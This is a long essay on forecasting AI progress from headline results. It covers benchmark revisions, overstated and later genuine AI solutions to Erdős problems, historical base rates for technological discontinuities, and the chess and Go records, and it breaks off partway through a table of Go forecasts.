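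GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main problems and 38% on the hardest tier, but on a version of the test that Epoch has since replaced. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the second version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It had originally estimated that 7% were faulty. Both o3 scores also come from the old version, in which a model could lose a point for a right answer, so a forecaster shouldn't put old and new scores on one trend line.

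### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Erdős left more than a thousand problems in his papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website that marks each as open or solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about a problem listed as open and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then found solutions to nine more problems in the same way, and partial solutions to another 11.

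Sellke wrote that the ten problems had been "listed as open". OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts and Bloom's reply that Weil's claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted his post. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution.

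The wording mattered because the two versions are evidence of different abilities. GPT-5 would have been very unlikely to produce ten original proofs unless it could do research mathematics, but it could find ten forgotten papers just by searching very well. A forecaster who had raised her estimate of AI's mathematical ability should have fully reversed that increase. She could reasonably still have raised her estimate of AI's ability to search the literature by a smaller amount, since the model had found papers that specialists had missed.

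She could also overcorrect. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) treated the blunder as a sign that the company's path to superintelligent machines was getting "fuzzier". A mistaken announcement shows that a company is careless about its claims, but it is hardly evidence that its models will fail at the task, and within three months a model had succeeded.

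The first attempts repeated the October mistake on a smaller scale. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted what he believed was the first solution to an open Erdős problem by an AI working alone. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a proof of problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

The best account of the failures behind such successes comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 this team, led by Google DeepMind, gave its system all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. The system produced 212 candidate solutions, of which the mathematicians could definitely grade 200:

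| Result of grading | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Five new solutions from 700 problems is a rate of 0.7%. The count had been as high as nine before the team searched the literature more thoroughly, and its experts thought none of the five amounted to a research paper. They also noted that the proof of problem 728 closely followed earlier human work. At that stage the claim "AI solves open Erdős problems" was true, but it should have moved a forecast about AI in research mathematics only slightly.

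Much stronger results followed. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. In August OpenAI's Astra model settled three more of Erdős's problems. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists them as numbers 146, 180 and 183. Bloom's site then had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

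A count of solved problems is still a poor measure of progress. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody had seriously tried many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. A problem can stay open for 50 years because it was neglected. Epoch's test avoids most of this weakness because Bloom chose its 68 problems in August 2026 as the most difficult and interesting still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

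### What to find out before updating

The forecaster should first ask how many problems the system attempted, including those it failed to solve. Epoch complained in September 2026 that AI companies had disclosed little about this. The same month, a group of mathematicians who had surveyed their colleagues published recommendations for AI companies, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI drew on these recommendations for its October release and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing statistics on how many problems it had attempted. With such statistics, the forecaster can calculate a success rate instead of relying on a list of successes.

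She also needs to know how much computing power the result took and what it cost. OpenAI said the average result in that release took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking, but that average leaves out any time spent on failed attempts. Cost can also change what a score means. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, reported that GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, answered nine for $1,888, about 50 times as much.

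Human help is harder to quantify. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI described an earlier entry as the work of a model under "limited human supervision". Its staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry and kept returning to the problems with newer versions of the model, which was still in training. The model solved two problems at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more later. This is good evidence of what the staff and the model could do together over several days, but weaker evidence of what the model would do alone.

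A result is also stronger evidence if someone chose the test before seeing the results. First Proof fixed its ten problems beforehand, gave each system 24 hours without human input, and had 30 experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. If a company tries hundreds of problems and then announces the most famous one it solved, it has chosen its test afterwards, and the forecaster should use the weaker likelihood ratio.

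Finally, she should find out whether anyone outside the company has repeated the result. Outsiders can check a proof without the model, but to learn how often the model succeeds they have to run it themselves, as Epoch did with o3. They cannot do that while the company keeps the model private.

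## Measuring how far a result lies off its trend

Once a forecaster has checked a headline result and believes it, she still has to decide how far it exceeds what the earlier data gave her reason to expect. The most thorough attempt to measure such surprises is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The group wanted to know how often technologies of any kind had leapt ahead of their trends, as a starting point for judging whether AI will. It last changed the results substantially in April 2020.

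### From a metric to a number of years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, then looked for metrics with historical data. A single technology can have many metrics. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, they could have used the weight of cotton one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of workers injured.

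According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers next calculated the past rate of progress as the average rate between the first and last points of a chosen stretch of data, rather than the slope of a line of best fit. They judged by eye where the stretch should begin and whether growth was linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year). When progress seemed to speed up, they waited for two fast points in a row before adopting a faster trend.

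For each new point on a linear trend, they then calculated

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since the last value.

In one example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values. If the jump to 800 had followed a century without progress, the discontinuity would have been zero, even if the jump startled people at the time.

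*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. Two years later, in 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

AI Impacts reports any discontinuity of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred years "large". Many of these are not very surprising, because the earlier data are too sparse or uneven to extend with confidence. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, therefore labelled a discontinuity "robust" if she judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend but did not get the label, because the figures for earlier gins are noisy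 and unreliable. Grace says she would not have been surprised if more work had changed one or two entries on the list of large robust discontinuities, but would have been surprised if it had added or removed more than three.

### What the search found

The group examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more in 20 of them. Of these discontinuities, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can move several metrics.

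| Event | Metric | Approximate years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
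| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Neither of the two AI trends in the set, chess program ratings and error rates in the ImageNet contest, contained a discontinuity of even ten years, though Grace notes that two is not very many.

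Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's argument about EfficientZero that a measure is more likely to jump when few people are trying to improve it. Shipbuilders, for example, usually want a profitable ship more than a big one. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for four decades, but it never filled its holds, and its owners lost money on it for years.

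Other jumps came from steady progress that the metric did not record. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one had the range to make it. By 1919 they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could also have forecast the jump from missiles, because a missile must reach a very high speed to cross an ocean.

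A jump may also signal faster progress to come. The rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a real jump should raise her estimate of the rate of progress as well as the level.

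### Using the base rate

AI Impacts found that, on average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities. It had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

Suppose the forecaster follows a benchmark and a new score appears to be a century ahead of its trend. She starts with a 1.4% chance that any given point is a real jump of that size. She thinks a real jump has a 90% chance of looking like one, and an ordinary point has a 10% chance of looking like one, perhaps because someone recorded an earlier score wrongly or ran the new test under easier conditions. (The 90% and 10% figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 new points, 14 would be real jumps, and about 13 of those would look like jumps. About 99 of the 986 ordinary points would also look like jumps. About 13 of the 112 apparent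 jumps would be real, or about 11%.

The evidence has still raised her probability eightfold. Checking for ordinary explanations could raise it much further. If those checks would expose nine out of ten false alarms and the result passes them, the probability that the jump is real rises to 56%. But if the true base rate is 0.5% because the researchers picked unusually jumpy trends, her estimate before the checks falls from 11% to about 4%. She should also start from a higher base rate if she cares about jumps of ten years or more, since the search found six times as many of those as large, robust jumps.

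Forecasts usually concern years rather than data points, and AI Impacts gives two yearly rates for large robust discontinuities. The first, about 0.1%, is the average of the rates for each trend, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. The second, about 0.02%, is the rate across the pooled years of all the metrics, so the longest trends count the most. Suppose one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 1,900. Their rates are 1% and zero, which average 0.5%, but one jump in 2,000 pooled years is 0.05%.

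The two figures also seem to count different things. The second refers to discontinuities in general, and 88 of them at 0.02% a year implies about 440,000 years of data, which is plausible because the altitude series alone starts around 350,000 BC. If so, the pooled rate for large robust discontinuities is only about 0.003% a year. Neither the pooled rate nor the average by trend is much use for AI, because the first mostly describes prehistory and the second still includes long periods when hardly anyone was trying to improve the metric. The rate per data point is a better guide for judging a new benchmark score, though it too depends on how often people record results.

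### Sempere's count

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's material on the history of technology and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, whether the progress of each had been discontinuous. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives a base rate of 24% among the 50 technologies.

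This is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history, so it doesn't conflict with the 1.4% per data point. Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 would meet the "large and robust" standard, which would leave 4 of the 50, or 8%. He also found that the first big jump came on average 88 years after the technology began (counting from 1750 for older technologies). From this he estimated a yearly chance of about 1% for technologies that jump at all, and about 0.1% for technologies in general. For AI, he adjusted by feel to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity and, if there is going to be one, perhaps a 2% chance of it each year.

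Sempere's method let him include technologies without good numerical data, but he had to rely on his own impressions, and he admitted that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. In the discussion under his post, a member of the AI Impacts team said the team had investigated eight of the same technologies, seven of which Sempere had listed as plausibly big discontinuities. The team had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. That roughly matches Sempere's guess of one-third, although eight cases are too few to establish much.

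The same person suspected that broad categories inflated the count, since "robotics" covers many more technologies than "condoms" and is therefore more likely to contain a jump somewhere. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24% of each. So breadth did not explain the big jumps, although broad categories had more medium-sized ones.

Another participant accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a jump at some point in a field's history, but gave less than a 5% chance to a jump in AI around human-level ability, the point that matters most. That is only one of the places a jump could occur. He also argued that 60 years of effort had used up many of the easy improvements, and that nobody could name anything likely to cause a sudden leap. He disputed several of the 12 cases as well. Petroleum use may have risen sharply, for example, but that happens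 whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and it doesn't mean that people's ability to heat their homes jumped. The new type of transistor that Sempere had counted was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. A third participant cited data showing that the new transistor's invention in 1959 hardly changed the growth in computing power per dollar.

The first of these arguments is correct regardless of the others. If a technology has a 24% chance of a big jump over a century, and the risk is the same every year, the chance in any one year is about 0.3%. The argument from effort is less secure, because people had also worked hard on explosives before 1945, and nuclear weapons came from a part of physics that earlier explosives makers had not known about.

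### Disputes about the yardstick

Years of past progress are an odd unit, because a year represents more improvement in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. The Washington Monument beat the height record by about nine metres in 1884, which counts as a discontinuity of over a century (though not a robust one) because the record had grown by only about 1.4 centimetres a year on average between 10,000 BC and 1311. In a field whose metric doubles every year, a result would have to be 1,024 times better than predicted to be ten years ahead. One critic of the project complained that this measure rules out most recent technologies, and proposed measuring jumps against the general pace of technological progress instead of in years of the field's own past progress.

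Years are still the right unit for some purposes. If a government expects ten years to prepare for a capability and the capability arrives four years early, the government loses four years of preparation, however fast the field was moving. The thresholds of 10 and 100 years are harder to defend for AI, where a jump of three or four years could disrupt most plans. A forecaster can keep the method but set a threshold that suits her decision. She should also report the multiple by which the result beat the prediction, since "three years early" could mean a score 10% higher or eight times as high.

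The size of a discontinuity also depends on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. The George Washington Bridge's discontinuity of 130 years assumes linear growth. Assuming exponential growth reduces it to about 54 years, which would remove the bridge from the list of ten. The *Great Eastern*'s 400 years already assume exponential growth, but Grace notes that warship sizes had been following a steeper curve, and that the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The metric also matters. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere measured the ship by length and found a discontinuity of about 40 years, since at 211 metres it was not quite twice as long as earlier ships.

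One sceptic concluded that such measurements were close to worthless, because anyone who searches long enough can find a metric on which a development looks smooth. Someone else objected that a system may be on trend by one measure and still leap ahead on another that matters more. Both objections are good reasons to choose the metric and scale before the result arrives, but weaker reasons to give up measuring, since some jumps are large on any sensible metric and scale. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend and would be millions of years ahead of a linear one.

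A third dispute concerns what causes the jumps. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Germany may have been able to build something like the Paris Gun years earlier but had no use for a gun that fired so high and so inaccurately. A participant in the discussion of Sempere's count argued that forecasters should separate such cases from jumps due to new ideas, because they can watch budgets. The largest AI projects at the time cost about $100 million. He estimated that a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. The computing used in AI was already growing so fast that even this much spending would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

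Others replied that several jumps on the original list had come from spending, and that nobody had checked whether a major government was hiding such a project. The cause of a jump matters for what the forecaster should expect next, but not for measuring the jump's size. Someone who has multiplied a budget by 100 will struggle to do so again, whereas rivals can often copy a new idea cheaply and build on it.

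### Prediction intervals

Measuring a discontinuity in years also leaves out how closely earlier points followed the trend. AI Impacts accounts for this with its "robust" label, which depends on one person's judgement. A prediction interval accounts for it by calculating a range around the forecast that should contain the new point with a stated probability. If errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast, and the 80% interval 1.28. In an example from the textbook chapter *Prediction intervals*, the forecast is 3,830 and the standard deviation is 22, so the 80% interval runs from 3,802 to 3,858.

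The interval has to widen as the forecast reaches further ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. If s is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, and the forecaster has m past changes from which to estimate the average, then the standard deviation of her error h years ahead is

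s × √(h + h²/m).

The first term comes from the h new shocks. The second comes from her error in estimating the average change, whose effect grows with every year she extends the line.

The formula also works without logarithms, so it can be applied to the metric that went from 600 to 800 in five years. The forecast was 610. If the forecaster has 20 past yearly changes with a standard deviation of 2 units, her 95% interval runs from about 600 to 620, and 800 is far outside it. If the standard deviation was 40, the interval runs from about 400 to 820, and 800 is inside it. (Both intervals use a multiplier of 2.09 instead of 1.96 because she also has to estimate the scatter.) In both cases, the discontinuity is 95 years at the past rate of two units a year. In the second case, though, that rate is uncertain by about nine units a year, so dividing by it gives an almost meaningless number.

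Small discontinuities can also be more surprising than they sound. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a point only four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. When the trend is short, a large jump can be less surprising than it sounds, because a few past changes give only a rough estimate of scatter. With four past changes instead of 20, the narrower interval above would be twice as wide, about 589–631. Only two ImageNet contests came before the 2012 result, and they give one yearly change, which isn't enough to estimate scatter.

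Farmer and Lafond tested their method on the costs of 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates using only earlier data, then comparing them with what happened. The formula, adjusted because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, predicted the size of the errors well. The data contained several trend breaks, but they were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. This is encouraging, although benchmark scores, which cannot go above 100%, may behave differently from costs.

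Comparing two trend lines is less of a safeguard than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The forecaster can replace the 10% false-alarm rate she guessed earlier with one taken from the interval. If a 95% interval is accurate, only 2.5% of ordinary points will land above it. With the same 1.4% base rate, and a 90% chance that a real jump lands above the interval, a point above it has a 34% chance of being a real jump instead of 11%. She still needs a wider interval for a result she noticed only because it stood out among many metrics.

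Calculating the scatter from how well a line fits the data used to draw it can make intervals too narrow, as it did in several studies that Farmer and Lafond cite. They instead measured the errors of forecasts made from earlier dates, which is safer. Even an accurate interval covers only the new point. Methods for detecting a lasting change, such as change-point models, also need results from after the jump.

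## Deep Blue in 1997 and the steady rise of chess programs

Computer chess has a longer record than most AI metrics, with decades of ratings before and after its most famous result. On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the sixth game of their match in New York, winning the match 3½–2½. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it had 480 chips designed only for chess and examined about 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. An earlier version with 216 chips had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The team thought that version already searched well enough, so they spent most of the time before the rematch improving how the machine judged positions.

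Before Deep Blue's win in 1997, no reigning champion had lost a match to a machine under standard conditions, and the news made front pages. Whether chess programs had suddenly improved is a separate question, and their ratings can help answer it.

### The ratings

Three years before Deep Blue's 1997 match, L. Stephen Coles found in *Computer Chess*, an article for the magazine Dr. Dobb's, that the best programs had been gaining about 40 Elo points a year since 1960, while the best humans gained about two. If both trends continued, the programs would catch up with the best humans in 1997, at a rating of about 2,820.

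The Swedish Chess Computer Association keeps a more careful record, based on thousands of games between programs. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the top rating on the association's list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. *Historic trends in chess AI* (AI Impacts) used the same list and found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the usual rate between 1984 and 2018. A jump equal to four years of progress came in 2008, long after Deep Blue. Some of it was probably an artefact, because the association moved to faster computers at about the time that a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

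But the association tests programs on standard hardware, so Deep Blue is not on its list. According to a ChessBase article, the first rating above 2,600 on the list came in 1999, two years after Deep Blue had beaten a player rated about 2,800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that no program on the list passed the highest human rating until 2006. Deep Blue could therefore have been a large leap even though the Swedish curve is smooth.

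The roboticist Hans Moravec included Deep Blue in the series of chess ratings he published in *Robot* (1998). The best rating in the series rises from 800 in 1956 to just over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. Grace's 2013 report reprints a chart that uses his figures for Deep Blue and its predecessors. Deep Blue does not stand out on it and, if anything, was a little weak for its date. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* notes that Moravec put its immediate predecessor, Deep Thought II, near 2,700 by 1994 and Deep Blue at no more than 2,750, well under the line through the earlier machines.

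Moravec's ratings are not very reliable, since AI Impacts could not find where he got them. The figures most favourable to a leap come from Coles, who rated Deep Thought II at only about 2,550, and Regan, who estimated Deep Blue's strength at 2,850, give or take 190, from the quality of its moves against Kasparov. That is a gain of 300 points in three years. At an earlier rate of 40 points a year, it would have taken 7.5 years, so the discontinuity is 4.5 years. Even the top of Regan's range, 3,040, gives a discontinuity of only about nine years. Deep Blue may have been a few years early, but these figures don't support a leap of ten years.

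Estimating the gain from hardware speed gives a similar answer. Coles reported that Deep Thought II could examine five million positions a second, so Deep Blue was about 25 times as fast, which is fewer than five doublings. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) gives an older estimate of 50 rating points per doubling and a newer one of 30. The extra speed was therefore worth roughly 140 to 230 points, or three to five years of ordinary progress, and IBM took three or four years to deliver it. A program needs about six times the speed to look one move further ahead, so exponential growth in computing power produced a roughly constant yearly gain in rating, which helps to explain why the trend was so straight. Grace attributed about half of all progress in chess to hardware.

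Deep Blue had a larger lead over ordinary computers than over its own predecessors, but ordinary computers soon caught up. Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, studied the 1997 games on a laptop running the commercial program Fritz while preparing for a match planned for 2001. In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), he recalls his shock at finding that Fritz played better than Deep Blue.

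### Forecasts made beforehand

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Norvig (2011), in *The Machine Age*, quotes him saying at about the same time that "there are now in the world machines that think". Simon was wrong by 30 years. The first program able to play a complete game dates from about 1957, and a rate of improvement cannot be measured from one program. On Moravec's figures, programs would have had to gain about 200 points a year to meet Simon's deadline. When Coles later asked him about the forecast, Simon defended it by saying he had expected more people to work on the problem. The forecast would have been more useful if he had stated that condition in 1957, because adding it afterwards mostly served to excuse the error.

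In 1968 the Scottish champion David Levy bet £500 that no program would beat him within ten years. By Coles's account, he was answering John McCarthy, another founder of AI, who had told him that one certainly would. Levy won the bet comfortably in 1978, then lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989. Unlike most forecasts about AI, the bet had a precise target and deadline, but McCarthy's ten years looks like another round number. Extending Coles's line backwards gives the best program a rating of about 2,060 in 1978, and the line reaches Levy's 2,440 in 1987 or 1988. Nobody had enough data to draw that line in 1968, and the comparison shows how much that mattered.

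In a book he wrote between 1986 and 1989, the inventor Ray Kurzweil projected from rating data that chess programs would overtake the best human in 1998, according to *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002). He observed that programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human rating was essentially fixed. His projection was one year late, and Coles's line gave the right year, 1997. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the gap closed by 38 points a year on Coles's figures, and an error of 100 points in either rating would have moved the crossing by more than two and a half years.

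Coles did not entirely trust his own trend line. He had heard that IBM was planning a machine with 1,000 processors and a rating of perhaps 3,400, so he suggested that the world champion might lose to a computer in 1994. The trend line turned out to be more accurate than this forecast based on inside information.

Experts had already drawn opposite conclusions from another kind of data. Regan describes two papers from 1990, both based on work with real chess machines. Hans Berliner and his colleagues tested programs against one another at different search depths and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The Deep Thought team projected that searching 14 or 15 moves deep would bring a rating of 3,400. Deep Blue ended up between the two forecasts. Murray Campbell, who later helped build it, co-wrote both papers.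 To turn its measurements into a forecast, each group had to assume how search depth would affect playing strength at levels nobody had reached. Kurzweil and Coles assumed only that ratings would keep rising as before.

That assumption was less popular at the time than it now seems. In an interview that Müller and Schaeffer quote, Campbell recalled that people expected progress to tail off at master level, a rating of around 2,200. When programs passed that, people redrew the graph to tail off at 2,400, and later at 2,500.

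### Crossing the champion's rating

Steady progress can look sudden when it crosses a threshold people care about. Suppose a program gains 45 rating points a year and the champion's rating stays fixed. Five years before the ratings meet, the program is 225 points behind and should score about 21% against the champion. Five years after, it should score about 79%. Its chance of winning a six-game match changes even faster. If no games are drawn, that chance is 2% five years before the ratings meet, 34% when they are equal (many matches would be tied 3–3) and 88% five years after. Anyone who followed only the matches would see machines go from hopeless to dominant in a decade, even though they improved at a constant rate.

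The choice of scale can also make the same history look steady or explosive, as Ed Felten points out in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a straight line, but converting each rating into odds of winning turns the line into an exponential curve. A gain of 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year. The year 1997 stands out on either graph only when the human rating is drawn across it.

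The match was also a poor measure of Deep Blue's strength. The machine's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating 58 points above Kasparov's, and its 2 out of 6 in 1996 to a rating 120 points below. Taken literally, these scores imply that it gained almost 180 points in 15 months. But Regan's analysis of the moves showed no sign of such a gain. It rated the 1996 machine at 2,915 and the 1997 machine at 2,850, each with a margin of error of about 200 points. Kasparov led 6½ to 5½ over the two matches.

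A narrow win is consistent with a wide range of strengths. Again ignoring draws, a machine 50 points weaker than Kasparov would have won a six-game match about 22% of the time, and a machine 100 points stronger about 63% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of the stronger machine is therefore less than three. Even that evidence is weakened by the fact that Kasparov lost the deciding game after playing his opening moves in the wrong order. Kramnik remained convinced that Kasparov had been much the stronger player and had lost his nerve. He may be too generous to a colleague, but six games are too few to rule out his view.

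### Deep Blue and AI in general

A forecaster who believed the trend in chess ratings would have given Deep Blue perhaps a one-in-three chance of winning in 1997, whether she expected AI in general to advance quickly or slowly. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and the result should hardly have changed her forecast. Anyone arguing that the win mattered beyond chess needed evidence other than the match score.

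Within weeks of the match, the columnist Charles Krauthammer argued in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) that enough calculation had turned into something like judgement, since Deep Blue's builders had not tried to imitate human thought. His evidence was the second game, because he attributed the result of the decisive sixth to a blunder. Kasparov had steered the second game into a blocked position with little to calculate, the kind in which computers had usually played aimlessly, and Deep Blue gradually outplayed him. Grandmasters said they would have taken its play for a great human player's. Krauthammer thought the same change might happen outside chess, though a more general intelligence might take decades.

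Moravec's argument was about computing power. He estimated that the human brain does the work of a computer running at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and that Deep Blue's chips did the work of one running at 3 million. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book, he explained that most AI researchers had only about 1 MIPS to work with from 1960 to 1990, while chess attracted far more computing power because of its prestige. On this view, chess was an early sign of what would happen in other fields once ordinary computers caught up. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he expected cheap machines to have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s.

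Coles had given the opposite answer before the match. He asked what a computer champion would mean for the rest of AI and replied, "Sadly, not much." He thought brute-force search might help someone build a machine for Go or checkers, but would not carry over to robotics or to programs that imitate an expert's advice. The design of Deep Blue supports him. Its engineers had built a fixed list of features for evaluating positions into its chips, and could change the features' weights but not add new ones. By Moravec's own figures, the part of the machine that could do anything besides chess ran at about 1,000 MIPS, or one three-thousandth of the total. Kasparov later came to a similar view, telling a conference that Deep Blue had been "as intelligent as your alarm clock" (Fortune, 2018).

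For nearly two decades events supported Coles. Even his modest hope for other board games was premature, since at the end of 2014 the best humans were still just ahead of programs at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and further ahead at Go. Kramnik's laptop also weakens Krauthammer's argument. If a commercial program could soon match or improve on Deep Blue's quieter, positional moves, humanlike judgement in chess did not require anything close to general intelligence. A more general method reached the top of chess in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game, but it grew out of the company's work on Go rather than out of computer chess.

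Moravec's forecast has held up better, because much more computing power did bring machines many other human skills, and by the 2020s they were writing fluently and proving theorems. But Deep Blue was weak evidence for it. To make the match fit his estimate of the brain's power, Moravec had to assume that Kasparov could apply about 3% of it to chess. If the true figure were 0.03%, the same match would imply a brain 100 times as powerful. The computing power needed for championship chess also turned out to depend heavily on the software. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that a modern program reaches Kasparov's rating on a desktop computer from 1994. Moravec estimated that personal computers of that time ran at 10 to 30 MIPS, and his figure for Deep Blue was at least 100,000 times as high.

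## Go projections before 2016 and the AlphaGo result

Go programs are less well documented than chess programs. Forecasts made between 1997 and 2015 put a computer's victory over the best Go players from four to a hundred years away. AlphaGo's victory came decades early by some of these forecasts and almost exactly on time by others.

Go's handicap system let people track how far programs were behind professionals long before any program could win an even game. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, so a program that needs nine stones to beat a professional is further behind than one that needs four. Each stone is worth roughly one amateur rank. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with smaller steps.

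### Seven dated forecasts

Deep Blue's victory turned attention to Go. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a New York Times article from two months later: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." But that August, players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, put the chance of a computer becoming Go champion before 2020 at about 60%, as Finney (1997) noted in *Computers and games*.

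Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, predicted a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). A year later, the researcher Bob Hearn calculated that it would take 32 years. Rémi Coulom, who had written Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest programs of the time, guessed "maybe ten years" in Levinovitz's Wired article *The Mystery of Go* (2014), and added that he did not like to make predictions. The last two forecasts come from Miles Brundage's blog post *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), which appeared between AlphaGo's matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, made his forecast in 2011 by extending the trend in playing strength. Michael Bowling, who had essentially solved one form of poker by computer, gave Brundage his estimate at a conference in 2015.

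| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | New York Times | A hundred years, maybe longer | 2097 or later | Impression of the game's difficulty |
| 1997 | Foresight Exchange | About 60% chance of a computer champion | Before 2020 | Betting odds |
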